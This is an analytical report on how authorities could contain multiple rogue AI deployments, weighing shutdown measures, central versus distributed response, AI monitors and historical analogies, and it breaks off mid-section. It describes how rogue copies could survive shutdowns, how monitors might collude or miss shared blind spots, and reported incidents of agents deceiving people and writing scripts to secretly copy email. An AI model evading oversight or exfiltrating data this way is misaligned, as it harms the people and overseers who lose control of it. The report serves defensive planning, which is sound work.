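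How small a deployment can be depends on its model. A model with 5 terabytes of weights would need about 63 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them, while Qwen3.6-27B needs only one. A deployment that is easy to hide will therefore usually run a weaker model, although Qwen3.6-27B did as well in the Palisade tests as GPT-5.4, a leading model released in March 2026. An agent that uses a company's model over the internet needs hardly any hardware of its own, but the company can cut it off. The agent becomes much harder to stop if it can switch to a model with open weights, because nobody can recall those weights.

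On this evidence, a developer has a good chance of removing every deployment from its own data centre, especially if it acts early. Once capable agents can run outside it and find new machines by themselves, an authority can probably keep their numbers down, but it should not count on removing them all.

### Means of removal and what they cost

An authority would normally start by ending the agents' runs, because this does the least harm to everyone else. AISI did this within about an hour of noticing its incident and lost little except the tests. Ending runs works only on machines the authority can reach, and it leaves the weights in place. If staff do it too soon, they may also not learn which other systems the agents were in contact with.

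Revoking an agent's credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to access accounts, prevents it from returning the same way. This causes little disruption if the authority knows which credentials the agent holds. Otherwise, the authority may have to revoke everyone's, which stops ordinary work until staff have new ones. Revocation fails if the agent has opened accounts that nobody knows about.

Cutting off rented computing and payments can disrupt deployments outside the developer's premises, but nearly all customers are innocent. Suppose 50 of a cloud company's million accounts belong to rogue agents, and a test flags 98 per cent of those but also 1 per cent of the rest. Cutting off every flagged account would remove 49 rogue accounts and about 10,000 lawful ones. The company could have people check the flagged accounts first, but the agents would keep copying themselves in the meantime.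 Cutting off payments also doesn't stop agents that use stolen computing time.

Beyond this point, the authority has to interfere with infrastructure that many people depend on. Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts such measures into three classes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down whole regions of cloud computing or parts of the network, and Class 2 means emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as the power supply. He expects an abrupt jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because systems that have spread beyond one data centre are unlikely to have stopped at two or three.

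Isolating networks mainly helps slow the systems' spread and prevent them from contacting each other. It doesn't stop a copy that has its own weights and a local processor. A Class 1 measure also works only if the systems depend on infrastructure the authority can control, and Gruetzemacher notes that a sophisticated system might instead have spread to consumer devices. In his scheme, the closest match to many uncoordinated rogue deployments is a "swarm" of modestly capable agents that are individually unsophisticated but hard to eradicate as a group.

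He describes three more extreme options that Vermeer, of the American research organisation RAND, assessed in 2025:

- **AI tools built to fight rogue AI.** One would hunt down rogue systems, and another would multiply quickly and use up the computing resources they need. Gruetzemacher thinks the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its prey, which could leave the authority with one more system to contain. Vermeer himself was unsure that the second tool could compete with a rogue AI.
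- **A global shutdown of the internet.** Vermeer considered a complete shutdown particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial one could still disrupt the systems, though they would probably go on spreading.
- **A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the ground can damage electrical equipment over a very wide area. Gruetzemacher places this in Class 2, whose measures would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

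Gruetzemacher wants the authority to adopt a class of measures once the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures themselves would cause. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out the chance that the measures will fail. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage, the authority gives it a 25 per cent chance of happening, and a network shutdown would do 10 units of damage. If the shutdown were sure to remove every copy, it would prevent 25 units of damage on average, well above the 10 it would cause. If there is a 64 per cent chance that a surviving copy brings back the whole danger, it prevents only 9. The shutdown may then be justified only if the authority can use the time it gains, for example to find the remaining copies.

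He also recommends different procedures for accidents and for hostile systems. For accidents, he proposes circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. For systems that resist, he proposes deliberate steps of increasing severity, each of which stays in force until the authority has verified that the threat is over. An authority facing several unrelated systems may need both procedures at once, and may not know at first which one each system requires. The over-eager agents that METR found inside AI companies fall between accidents and hostile systems, since they had no hostile plan but sometimes deceived people.

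### Keeping the systems contained

A shutdown can stop every system without removing any of them. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment, which stops an incident, from neutralising the threat, which must happen before anyone lifts the restrictions. Otherwise, dormant copies could resume when the networks return, and a system might have arranged this before the shutdown. The surest remedy is to keep the restrictions in place or replace the affected computers and network equipment, but he doubts that anyone would accept either short of a near-existential disaster.

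In a scenario exercise in Washington, based on the published forecast *AI 2027*, a copy of a rogue AI system survived an attempt to shut it down. When the system openly went rogue, the players, who included well-known AI thinkers and former officials, shut it down internationally by unplugging the servers. They needed a few months to secure everything, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost, because it would probably find a way to rebuild its power. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have been able to compete with it.

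The exercise is weak evidence of what would happen, because it assumed a superintelligent opponent and the players judged the result themselves. It still shows why the order and speed of the steps matter. If copies double every four days, one copy that escapes the first sweep becomes about 180 in a month. An authority that plans to disconnect everything should also decide beforehand which AI systems it wants to keep for its own defence, and how it would know they were trustworthy.

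Preparation can make a shutdown less harmful. Gruetzemacher suggests securing food and medicine supplies, adding backup power, and fitting large power systems with physical switches that software can't override. Leaders who know the public could get through a shutdown would be more willing to order one in time. He presents these measures as politically easier than slowing AI development, but writes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. His framework leaves out detection and international coordination, so it assumes an authority already knows what it is facing.

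RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) deals with that earlier stage. It found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It warns that containment may not work if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone notices, and that firewalls and other traditional security measures may not be enough. It recommends that developers write procedures for escalating an alarm, rehearse them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw the agents' message board and advised that the run could continue, which supports the case for agreeing on a threshold in advance.

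The growth calculation suggests how many copies should trigger the alarm. An authority that can remove 20 copies a day, and expects them to double every four days, shouldn't wait until it counts 115. If approval takes four days, the number will double in the meantime, so the alarm has to go off at about 58. If the authority also thinks it sees only half of the copies, the alarm has to go off when staff have found 29.

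## Choosing between central command and a distributed response

An authority that expects copies of a rogue system to double every four days may have to act when staff have found only 29 of them. Suppose ten companies have found three copies each. No company has much reason for alarm, but under central command one body would receive all ten reports, count 30 copies and act at once. In a distributed response, each company would act on its own judgement, probably sooner and with better knowledge of its own machines, but without knowing about the other 27 copies.

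### Whole pictures and local knowledge

A centre can also prevent contradictory orders. Suppose one company lets a rogue agent keep running to learn which other agents it contacts, while another company closes an account that the agents share. This warns the agents, and the first company loses its evidence. A centre could have told the second company to wait. It could also send staff wherever they are most needed, which rival companies may not do for each other.

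The classic argument against central command is that the centre lacks local knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can gather all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns particular times and places and is held only by the people there. Running computers also depends on local knowledge. The night operator at a hospital's data centre knows that the strange burst of activity at two in the morning is the monthly payroll, and which server must never lose power. Much of this is not written down, so a headquarters would need a long time to collect it all.

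Hayek thought that people on the spot need to know something about the wider world as well as their local circumstances, and that prices give them this information in condensed form. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing why. Containment has no prices, and the nearest equivalent is probably a short shared warning, such as a sign that identifies a known rogue model, which a site can use without knowing how others discovered it.

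W. Ross Ashby described another limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under his law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. If no response gives the same result against two different disturbances, the number of different results can't fall below the number of kinds of disturbance divided by the number of responses. In that case, a centre with three standard orders that faces 12 kinds of rogue deployment will get at least four different results, though it wants only one.

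The number of responses needed depends on how much the rogue systems differ. A hundred copies of one model may all pose the same problem, and one order from the centre may deal with them all. Twelve deployments with different models, aims and hosts may need twelve different responses, which are easier to produce if many people can improvise. But Ashby's law is about the number of different responses available, wherever the people choosing them sit, so ten sites that follow the same manual have no more variety than one headquarters that follows it.

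Large organisations tend to reduce their own variety. In *The Singleton Paradox*, an article on AI and war, Zweibelson (2023) uses the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's term "machine bureaucracy" for an organisation that oversimplifies a complex situation so that its procedures can keep running. A headquarters that sorted every incident into one of three categories would be oversimplifying in this way.

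Central command also creates a single point of failure. Suppose one centre protects ten sites and is out of action 1 per cent of the time. If each site instead protected itself and failed independently at the same rate, the average loss of cover would be the same. But when the centre fails, all ten sites lose protection at once, and a rogue system would have to attack only one target to cause this. Someone who can forge the centre's orders can also shut down lawful systems everywhere.

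### Ten sites and a surge of alerts

Suppose each of ten sites can handle 24 alerts an hour. In one hour, one site gets 60 alerts and the other nine get 10 each. If every site works alone, the busy one falls 36 alerts behind while the others are idle more than half the time. A centre that pooled all the staff could handle 240 alerts an hour, enough to clear all 150.

Referring an alert to the centre takes time, though. If it takes 30 minutes and the rogue system behind the alert doubles every 20 minutes, the system grows by a factor of

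2^(30/20) ≈ 2.8

before anyone acts. At the nine quiet sites this delay buys nothing, because their own staff could have dealt with the alert immediately.

At the busy site, the local queue soon becomes slower than the centre. After t hours the backlog is 36t alerts, and because the site clears 24 an hour, a new alert waits 1.5t hours. The wait reaches 30 minutes 20 minutes into the surge. After an hour it is 90 minutes, long enough for the system to grow almost 23-fold.

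The sites could instead handle the alerts they can and refer only the surplus. The busy site would then pass on 36 alerts an hour, and the other nine have capacity for 126.

| Arrangement | Wait at a quiet site | Wait at the busy site after one hour | Growth during the longest of these waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site works alone | None | 90 minutes | 22.6 times |
| Every alert goes to the centre | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 2.8 times |
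| Only the surplus goes to the centre | None | None for 24 alerts an hour, 30 minutes for the other 36 | 2.8 times |

Pooling helps only if staff can handle alerts from a site they don't know. If Hayek's point applies and unfamiliar alerts take twice as long, the pooled staff can handle only 120 an hour, and the centre falls behind by 30 an hour. The mixed arrangement still works, because 36 unfamiliar alerts take as much time as 72 familiar ones, and staff at the quiet sites have that much time to spare.

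The example treats all alerts as equally important. In practice, an alert that looks trivial at one site may matter a great deal if nine other sites have had the same one. Sites should therefore send the centre a copy of every report, even when they handle the alert themselves.

### Central aims and local execution

Armies have long had to carry out one plan through many people who can't wait for orders. In the Prussian army of the nineteenth century, commanders increasingly told subordinates what to achieve and why, and left them to decide how. The US Army now calls this approach mission command. A centre coordinating the response to rogue AI systems could order every site to remove a certain family of models from its machines by noon, keep the records and spare anything a hospital depends on. Each site would choose its own means and could carry on if it lost contact with the centre.

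This works only if the people on the spot are competent, understand the aim as their commander does, and trust the commander to back them if they make an honest mistake. When on-call staff at OpenAI advised in June 2026 that the agents' run could continue, they had some freedom to judge but no clear aim to apply, because the company had not yet recognised communication between agents as a danger.

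An arrangement can also work without a central commander. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many bodies make decisions independently but take account of one another under shared rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, some for centuries. These users generally knew who belonged to the group and had a say in its rules. They watched one another, or hired monitors who answered to them. Penalties began small and rose with repeated offences, and users had inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Governments respected the users' right to organise, and larger systems consisted of smaller ones organised in layers.

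The leading AI developers meet some of these conditions. They are few, they know one another, and they all lose if an incident leads to a shutdown of the whole industry. But no developer can penalise a rival for hiding an incident, and anyone with a suitable processor can run an open-weight model without joining the group. Ostrom's villagers also had generations to adjust their rules. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems can change within days in ways that would take an organisation months, while laws and customs may take years to catch up. It also points out that sensible decisions by many separate actors are not guaranteed to produce a good result for the group.

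Ostrom's studies of American police forces may be more useful here. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, she recounted that small and medium-sized forces did at least as well as large ones at patrolling and answering calls, but that crime laboratories and dispatch centres benefited from being bigger. A police service could therefore do some of its work locally and share the rest, and an authority responsible for containment could do the same.

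### A distributed response that was tried

In November 2008, a worm called Conficker, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, began to spread among Windows computers. Every day, infected machines checked a new list of 250 internet addresses for instructions, and the worm's unknown author could take control of them by registering just one of those addresses. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the lists, so defenders could register or block the addresses first.

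No government directed this defence. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes an informal alliance of Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers, the registries that sell internet addresses, and ICANN, which coordinates the registries. About two dozen companies, along with universities and institutes, set up the alliance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*.

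One company, FireEye, had tried the same approach in late 2008 against Srizbi, another network of infected machines. With some help from others, it registered the addresses before the criminals could. This worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford it and the criminals regained control. The Conficker group, which shared the work among many organisations, was still blocking addresses in 2010.

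The worm's author responded to the defenders with a new version in February 2009. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 national and other registries. The group had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation in over 100 countries, and it blocked most of the addresses. But nearly a million machines had already received the new version despite the group's efforts. These machines could also pass updates directly to one another, which blocking addresses could not prevent.

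The longer list had a drawback for the author too. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses. If the defenders overlooked one address a day and the author registered it, about 1 per cent of the machines would find it that day, and about 26 per cent would find at least one such address within 30 days. With the original list, a single mistake could have let the author reach nearly all of them. A distributed defence can therefore be good enough despite occasional mistakes, depending on how the opponent is built.

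The group's members thought their greatest success was preventing the author from controlling the network. But in April 2009 the author, or someone who had rented the network, used machines with the newer version to install software that tricked people into paying for fake antivirus protection. It is also unclear how hard the author tried to control it. The Rendon Group based its study on interviews with 15 members, who then reviewed the draft, so it probably presents them favourably.

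The members were much less successful at removing the worm. A year after it appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still carried the early versions. That number seemed to have levelled off, but cleanup efforts were having no visible effect on it. Microsoft had published a patch before the worm was released, but each owner had to install it, and the group could not make them. Some members doubted that complete removal had ever been realistic.

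Nobody had publicly identified Conficker's author by the time of the study. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* lists this among the main failures. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* records that Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward. Volunteers could share evidence but had no power to search premises or make arrests.

The members' advice combines features of both models. They wanted future groups to work by consensus, without a hierarchy, but also to have a leadership team with a formal way of making decisions. A trusted neutral party would hold the data, and two or three paid staff would keep track of the details. They also wanted an official channel for warning the government, because they had been relying on personal contacts.

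The response to Conficker is strong evidence that competitors in many countries can act together against one clear target, but weaker evidence that they could contain several rogue AI systems. The infected machines all depended on one author, so they did little new harm if his orders didn't reach them. An AI agent can keep working without orders, and unrelated agents may not share a list of addresses that a defender could block.

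### Who can act in December 2026

Developers can act fastest, because they can end runs on their own machines without asking anyone. They also hold the records, though they don't always read them in time, and the public often has to rely on what developers choose to disclose. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident from a few weeks earlier, in which an agent wrote, but never ran, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

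The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the company behind it to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These powers apply to companies that put models on the European market. They were not designed for emergencies that unfold in hours, and recalling a model would not stop a stolen copy from running.

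In the United States, the main agreement is voluntary. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes it as the companies' commitment to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he may allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards.

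So far, the task force resembles a reporting centre more than a central command. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. That puts its deadline at about 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches and similar problems. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

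Federal law apparently still lets companies keep many such incidents to themselves. The charter proposes examining whether to make notification compulsory, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which also quotes a congresswoman's complaint that the task force has no backing from Congress. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the task force will look for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) calls for it to go further.

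The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate the department's AI investigations and prosecutions, keep them from interfering with one another and serve as the main contact for Clayton's group. This could reduce contradictory orders among prosecutors. Because the task force targets people and organisations that misuse AI, it would help more with finding a culprit than with stopping an AI agent.

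The government has little capacity to check what companies tell it. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of Clayton's task force, suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But the federal centre that tests AI models has only $10 million a year and no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The UK's equivalent has about eight times as much money. The White House had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept to the accord.

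Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could fill part of this gap. They may notice a rogue deployment sooner than a regulator would. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. However, the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or remove them, and an evaluator who sees a problem may have no power to stop it.

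On 25 September, the United States said that it and China, the two leading AI powers, would establish a communication channel for AI incidents, and China confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a direct channel for serious incidents as a goal of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent later said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. A working channel would let each government tell the other that an agent had crossed the border by accident, but it would not give either the right to order a shutdown in the other's territory.

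As of December 2026, therefore, no body can command a response across companies and countries. The response to a serious incident would be distributed, whether or not that is the better choice. Its weakest point is probably the exchange of reports. In the example of the ten companies, a duty to report might reveal the 30 copies within a day, but under present American arrangements the count would depend on each company choosing to report.

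### When the centre becomes the danger

A body that can switch off every AI system in a country might use that power for its own ends. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains how AI could help a few people seize a state. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part, but AI systems that obeyed only one leader could replace these people. Company leaders or officials could also build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, or keep the most powerful abilities to themselves. The report concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy, so the danger lies mostly in the future.

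Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. It also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

In an emergency, a containment authority might shut down all advanced AI except the systems it trusts for its own defence. Even if the authority had not planned this, whoever controls those systems would then have exclusive access to advanced AI, at a time when the public expects to follow emergency orders. A leader who wanted this outcome would have a motive to exaggerate an incident or delay declaring it over.

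One reply is that stopping AI systems takes much less power than running them. A body that can only shut systems down gets no obedient workforce and no new weapons. This is a good argument for giving the two powers to separate bodies. It is weaker if the authority needs its own AI to find the rogue systems, or if it can choose which companies to shut down, since it could then spare its friends.

Defenders of central command can also argue that a distributed response concentrates power too. If developers contain their own systems, their leaders may be the only people who know what those systems have done. Forethought lists the heads of leading AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, among the people most likely to stage a coup.

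The law could also limit the central command by making its orders lapse after three days unless a court or parliament renewed them, and by requiring a second body to approve any large shutdown. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many such safeguards, but expects some to be hard for a leader to remove alone. A rogue system that doubles every 20 minutes would grow eightfold during an hour's debate over approval, so the requirement makes sense for shutting down a region's computing but much less sense for ending one suspicious run.

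The authority also needs people to accept it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that coordination arrangements work only as long as those involved regard them as legitimate, and that people otherwise resist, evade or leave them. A company that fears a politically motivated shutdown will be slower to report an incident, which would deprive the central authority of the complete information that justifies centralising the response.

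### AI systems as one another's police

AI systems might be able to police one another. If many of them did, people would not need a strong central human command, and the watchers would be as fast as the systems they watched. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes something similar, in which agents deal with one another inside controlled markets, where records, reputations and human oversight keep the group's behaviour in check.

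The arithmetic of voting can look very favourable. Suppose ten AI monitors watch an agent, and each catches 90 per cent of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent runs. If any one monitor can stop a run, they will stop almost 10 per cent of innocent runs. If all ten have to agree, they will miss about 65 per cent of misbehaviour. If six votes are enough, they will miss only about 0.2 per cent of misbehaviour and stop almost no innocent runs.

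These figures hold only if the monitors make mistakes independently. If they share training and none of them recognises a kind of misbehaviour that makes up 5 per cent of cases, they will miss that 5 per cent under any voting rule, and adding more monitors with the same training won't help. Monitors from different developers should do better, though nobody knows how much their blind spots differ.

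The monitors might also stop opposing one another. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs that were supposed to compete learned to keep prices high without communicating. AI systems rewarded for reporting each other could likewise learn to stay silent. None of the OpenAI agents in July is known to have warned a human, but nobody had assigned them to monitor other agents, so this shows only that agents don't reliably report problems unprompted.

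AI monitors can fail collectively even when each does its job correctly. In an imagined example from Trivedi and colleagues, booking systems in San Francisco make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Each system pursues its own objective correctly, yet hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty. Monitors could escalate in a similar way if each treated the others' defensive measures as signs of an attack. One might cut a connection, another might mistake this for sabotage and cut two more, and the network could be down before a person had read the first alert.

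These problems are less serious if the AI systems report what they find and people decide how to respond. Developers could use monitors from several companies, plant test cases to check that each one still reports problems, and let the monitors pause a run but not attack another system. This arrangement still needs a central group of people who receive the reports and can overrule the monitors.

### Placing the tasks

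An authority facing rogue AI systems can handle different tasks at different scales, as the police forces that Ostrom studied could. Delay does the most harm to detection and small shutdowns, while the main problem for counting and attribution is organisations not sharing their evidence.

The people who verify containment need to have no stake in the result, because a developer wants to reopen and an authority wants to report success. They also need the complete records. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that a correct final result can hide a huge mistake along the way. Similarly, a rogue agent's last known instance may have stopped while a copy is still running because of something the agent did earlier.

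| Task | Best placed with | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers and suppliers of computing power, with a copy of every report to a centre | They have the records and know what is normal, but only a centre can add up the cases |
| Attribution | A national centre with legal power to obtain evidence, linked to other countries | The traces of one system may lie in many organisations, and volunteers can't compel anyone to hand them over |
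| Shutdown orders | Each site for its own machines; a centre, with outside approval, for measures that affect many sites | A small shutdown can't wait for a referral, and a large one can do great harm or serve a seizure of power |
| Repair | The owners of the affected machines, with tools, money and deadlines from the centre | Only owners know what else their machines do, but many won't act unaided |
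| Verification | Independent inspectors with access to full records | Neither the developer nor the body that ordered the shutdown should judge its own success |

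## Testing historical cases before relying on them

Nobody has yet seen one authority try to remove several capable rogue AI systems, so people who argue about the outcome often turn to history. They cite conquerors who beat divided peoples, soldiers who overthrew their masters and rebels who failed to combine. It is easy to pick a case that happens to favour one's own conclusion. Four questions help to test one:

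1. Which feature of the case produced the outcome?
2. Which side stands for the AI systems?
3. Does that feature hold for AI systems and the authority facing them?
4. Are there cases with the same feature and a different outcome?

The Conficker worm is poor evidence that cutting off AI agents' communications would make them harmless, because AI agents, unlike the machines the worm infected, can keep working without orders.

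### Three conquests

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that small forces have sometimes conquered much larger societies quickly, without overwhelming technology and while quarrelling among themselves. Afonso is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo infers that a takeover by a small AI system is less implausible than people sometimes think. The table gives his figures.

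| Conqueror | Own force | Opponent | Local allies | Disease or civil war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 at the landing | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Smallpox spread during the war |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | The Inca Empire, much bigger than the Aztec | Some of the Inca generals | Both had begun before he arrived |
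| Afonso, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | States around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannon than he had | Local rulers at odds with their neighbours | Neither |

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. They used much of that skill to find allies. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards in the final assault. Even by the lowest estimate of his allies' numbers, they were little more than 1 per cent of the attackers. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

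Readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that epidemics explain much of what happened in the Americas. Deaths alone would have done little to offset the Spanish disadvantage in numbers. If Cortés's 500 men faced five million people and nine in ten of those died, he was still outnumbered 1,000 to one. But an epidemic also kills commanders and leaves people unsure whom to obey, so a society may lose much more than nine tenths of its power to resist. Smallpox reached central Mexico only in 1520, after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, whereas disease had disrupted the Inca Empire before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Afonso's victories support the broader claim, though he wanted only to hold ports and had better ships.

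The conquistadors had some notable failures, though Kokotajlo denies that they had many. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, four of whom are known to have survived. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553, later drove the Spaniards out of their southern towns, and stayed independent until the nineteenth century. In northern Mexico, Spain fought the nomadic Chichimeca for about forty years and ended the war largely by giving them food and clothing. Unlike the Aztecs and Incas, whose emperors a few men could seize, the Mapuche and Chichimeca had no single ruler whose capture would have ended the fighting.

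Kokotajlo compares an AI system to the conquistadors and people to the divided locals. The roles can just as easily be reversed, with the authority as the united invader and the rogue systems as the divided peoples. The conquistadors' victories then support the authority's hope of defeating the systems one at a time. Their failures remove much of that support, because fifty unconnected deployments have no emperor to capture and so resemble the Mapuche, whom the Spanish failed to conquer, more than the Incas.

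The Spanish conquered Mexico and Peru despite fighting among themselves. Cortés had to defeat Narváez's army in the middle of his campaign, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war before they had subdued Peru. Kokotajlo therefore expects AI systems to be able to conquer the world even while competing fiercely with one another. But the Spaniards shared a language, a religion and a king, and any who were cut off among hostile strangers had good reason to stick together. Copies of one model may have something similar in common, but systems from different developers may not.

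### The Mamluks of Egypt

From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought foreign boys and trained them for years as soldiers, hoping that men without local families would be loyal to their owner. They called these soldiers Mamluks, which means "owned". A Mamluk's sons were born free and could not join the corps, and his land went back to the state when he died. The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who distrusted his own relatives, bought about a thousand such boys and housed them together on an island in the Nile.

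The sultan of Egypt died in 1249 during a war against French crusaders. His widow and officials hid his death, and the Mamluks then defeated the crusaders and captured their king. When the sultan's heir arrived and threatened to replace the Mamluks' senior officers, the Mamluks killed him. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (James Miller, 2026) stresses that the Mamluk officers already controlled the main army, the forts and the treasury when the old sultan died.

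The Mamluk case fits rogue deployments badly because it compares AI systems to trusted servants. A hidden agent with a little stolen computing time has nothing like a treasury or an army. The case better fits an AI system that the authority relies on, such as a tool for hunting rogue systems or a monitor that decides which other systems may run. The sultans' safeguards limited what a Mamluk could pass on to his sons but did nothing to stop the Mamluks from acting together, and their shared barracks probably helped them do so. The limit on inheritance also broke down later, when some Mamluk sultans left the throne to their sons.

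The Ottoman Janissaries are a counterexample. They too were slave soldiers whom the state had taken from their families as boys. They killed a sultan and blocked military reforms, but they never replaced the dynasty, and Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826. Armed servants may therefore be more likely to become impossible to command than to seize the throne.

The Mamluks' later history is relevant to whether disunity among AI systems would protect people. Egypt had 47 Mamluk sultans, who reigned for less than six years each on average, and a new sultan usually pushed out his predecessor's men. This feuding never returned power to the dynasty the Mamluks had overthrown.

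### Why most revolts failed

When the historical case is a slave revolt, the AI systems correspond to the rebels. The comparison covers only how people with a common opponent manage to act together, because the rebels had every right to their freedom and it does not follow that a rogue AI system has a similar right.

BnF's *Slave uprisings in french colonies* reports that historians have identified more than 100 armed rebellions by enslaved people in the Americas, and about as many failed conspiracies. Most rebellions involved a few dozen people. About fifteen had at least 1,000 participants, and nearly half of those took place in the French colony of Saint-Domingue between 1791 and 1793.

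Free-riding is one reason revolts on slave ships were rare. Marcum and Skarbek (2014), in *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?*, point out that all the captives would gain if some of them overpowered the crew, but those who fought risked death and conspirators risked torture, so each captive had a reason to leave the fighting to others. They argue that captives overcame this problem more easily when there were fewer of them and when they had more in common.

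Acting together may be easier for AI agents than for human captives. An agent that doesn't care whether its own run continues has less reason to let others take the risks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed little sign of free-riding. Copies of one model also have far more in common than any group of captives.

According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*, the historian David Richardson found that revolts on slave ships rarely succeeded but led traders to take precautions such as doubling their crews. He estimates that the added cost kept about a million people from being shipped across the Atlantic. Similarly, even if an authority defeats every rogue system, guarding against the next one may make AI much more expensive to run.

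Peasant revolts often failed because their leaders could not keep rebels from different regions united. In the German Peasants' War of 1525, bands of rebels in the south-west faced the army of the Swabian League, an alliance of princes, nobles and cities. Its commander made a treaty with a strong band near Lake Constance, which left him free to defeat others one at a time. Of the cases here, this one most directly supports dealing with divided opponents separately. The strategy depended on the Lake Constance peasants believing his offer and on news travelling slowly between the bands.

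### Why Haiti's revolt succeeded

The revolt in Saint-Domingue ended slavery there and led to Haiti's independence in 1804. Enslaved people made up nearly nine tenths of the population, but their numbers alone don't explain the result. The historian Eugene Genovese listed conditions that favoured revolts, including large plantations, absent owners, a high proportion of Africans and a divided ruling class. A review in The New York Review of Books objects that several of these conditions also existed in the Sea Islands and low country of South Carolina and Georgia, where enslaved people outnumbered whites about nine to one. By Genovese's logic, the region should have had important revolts, yet it had only one in nearly two hundred years.

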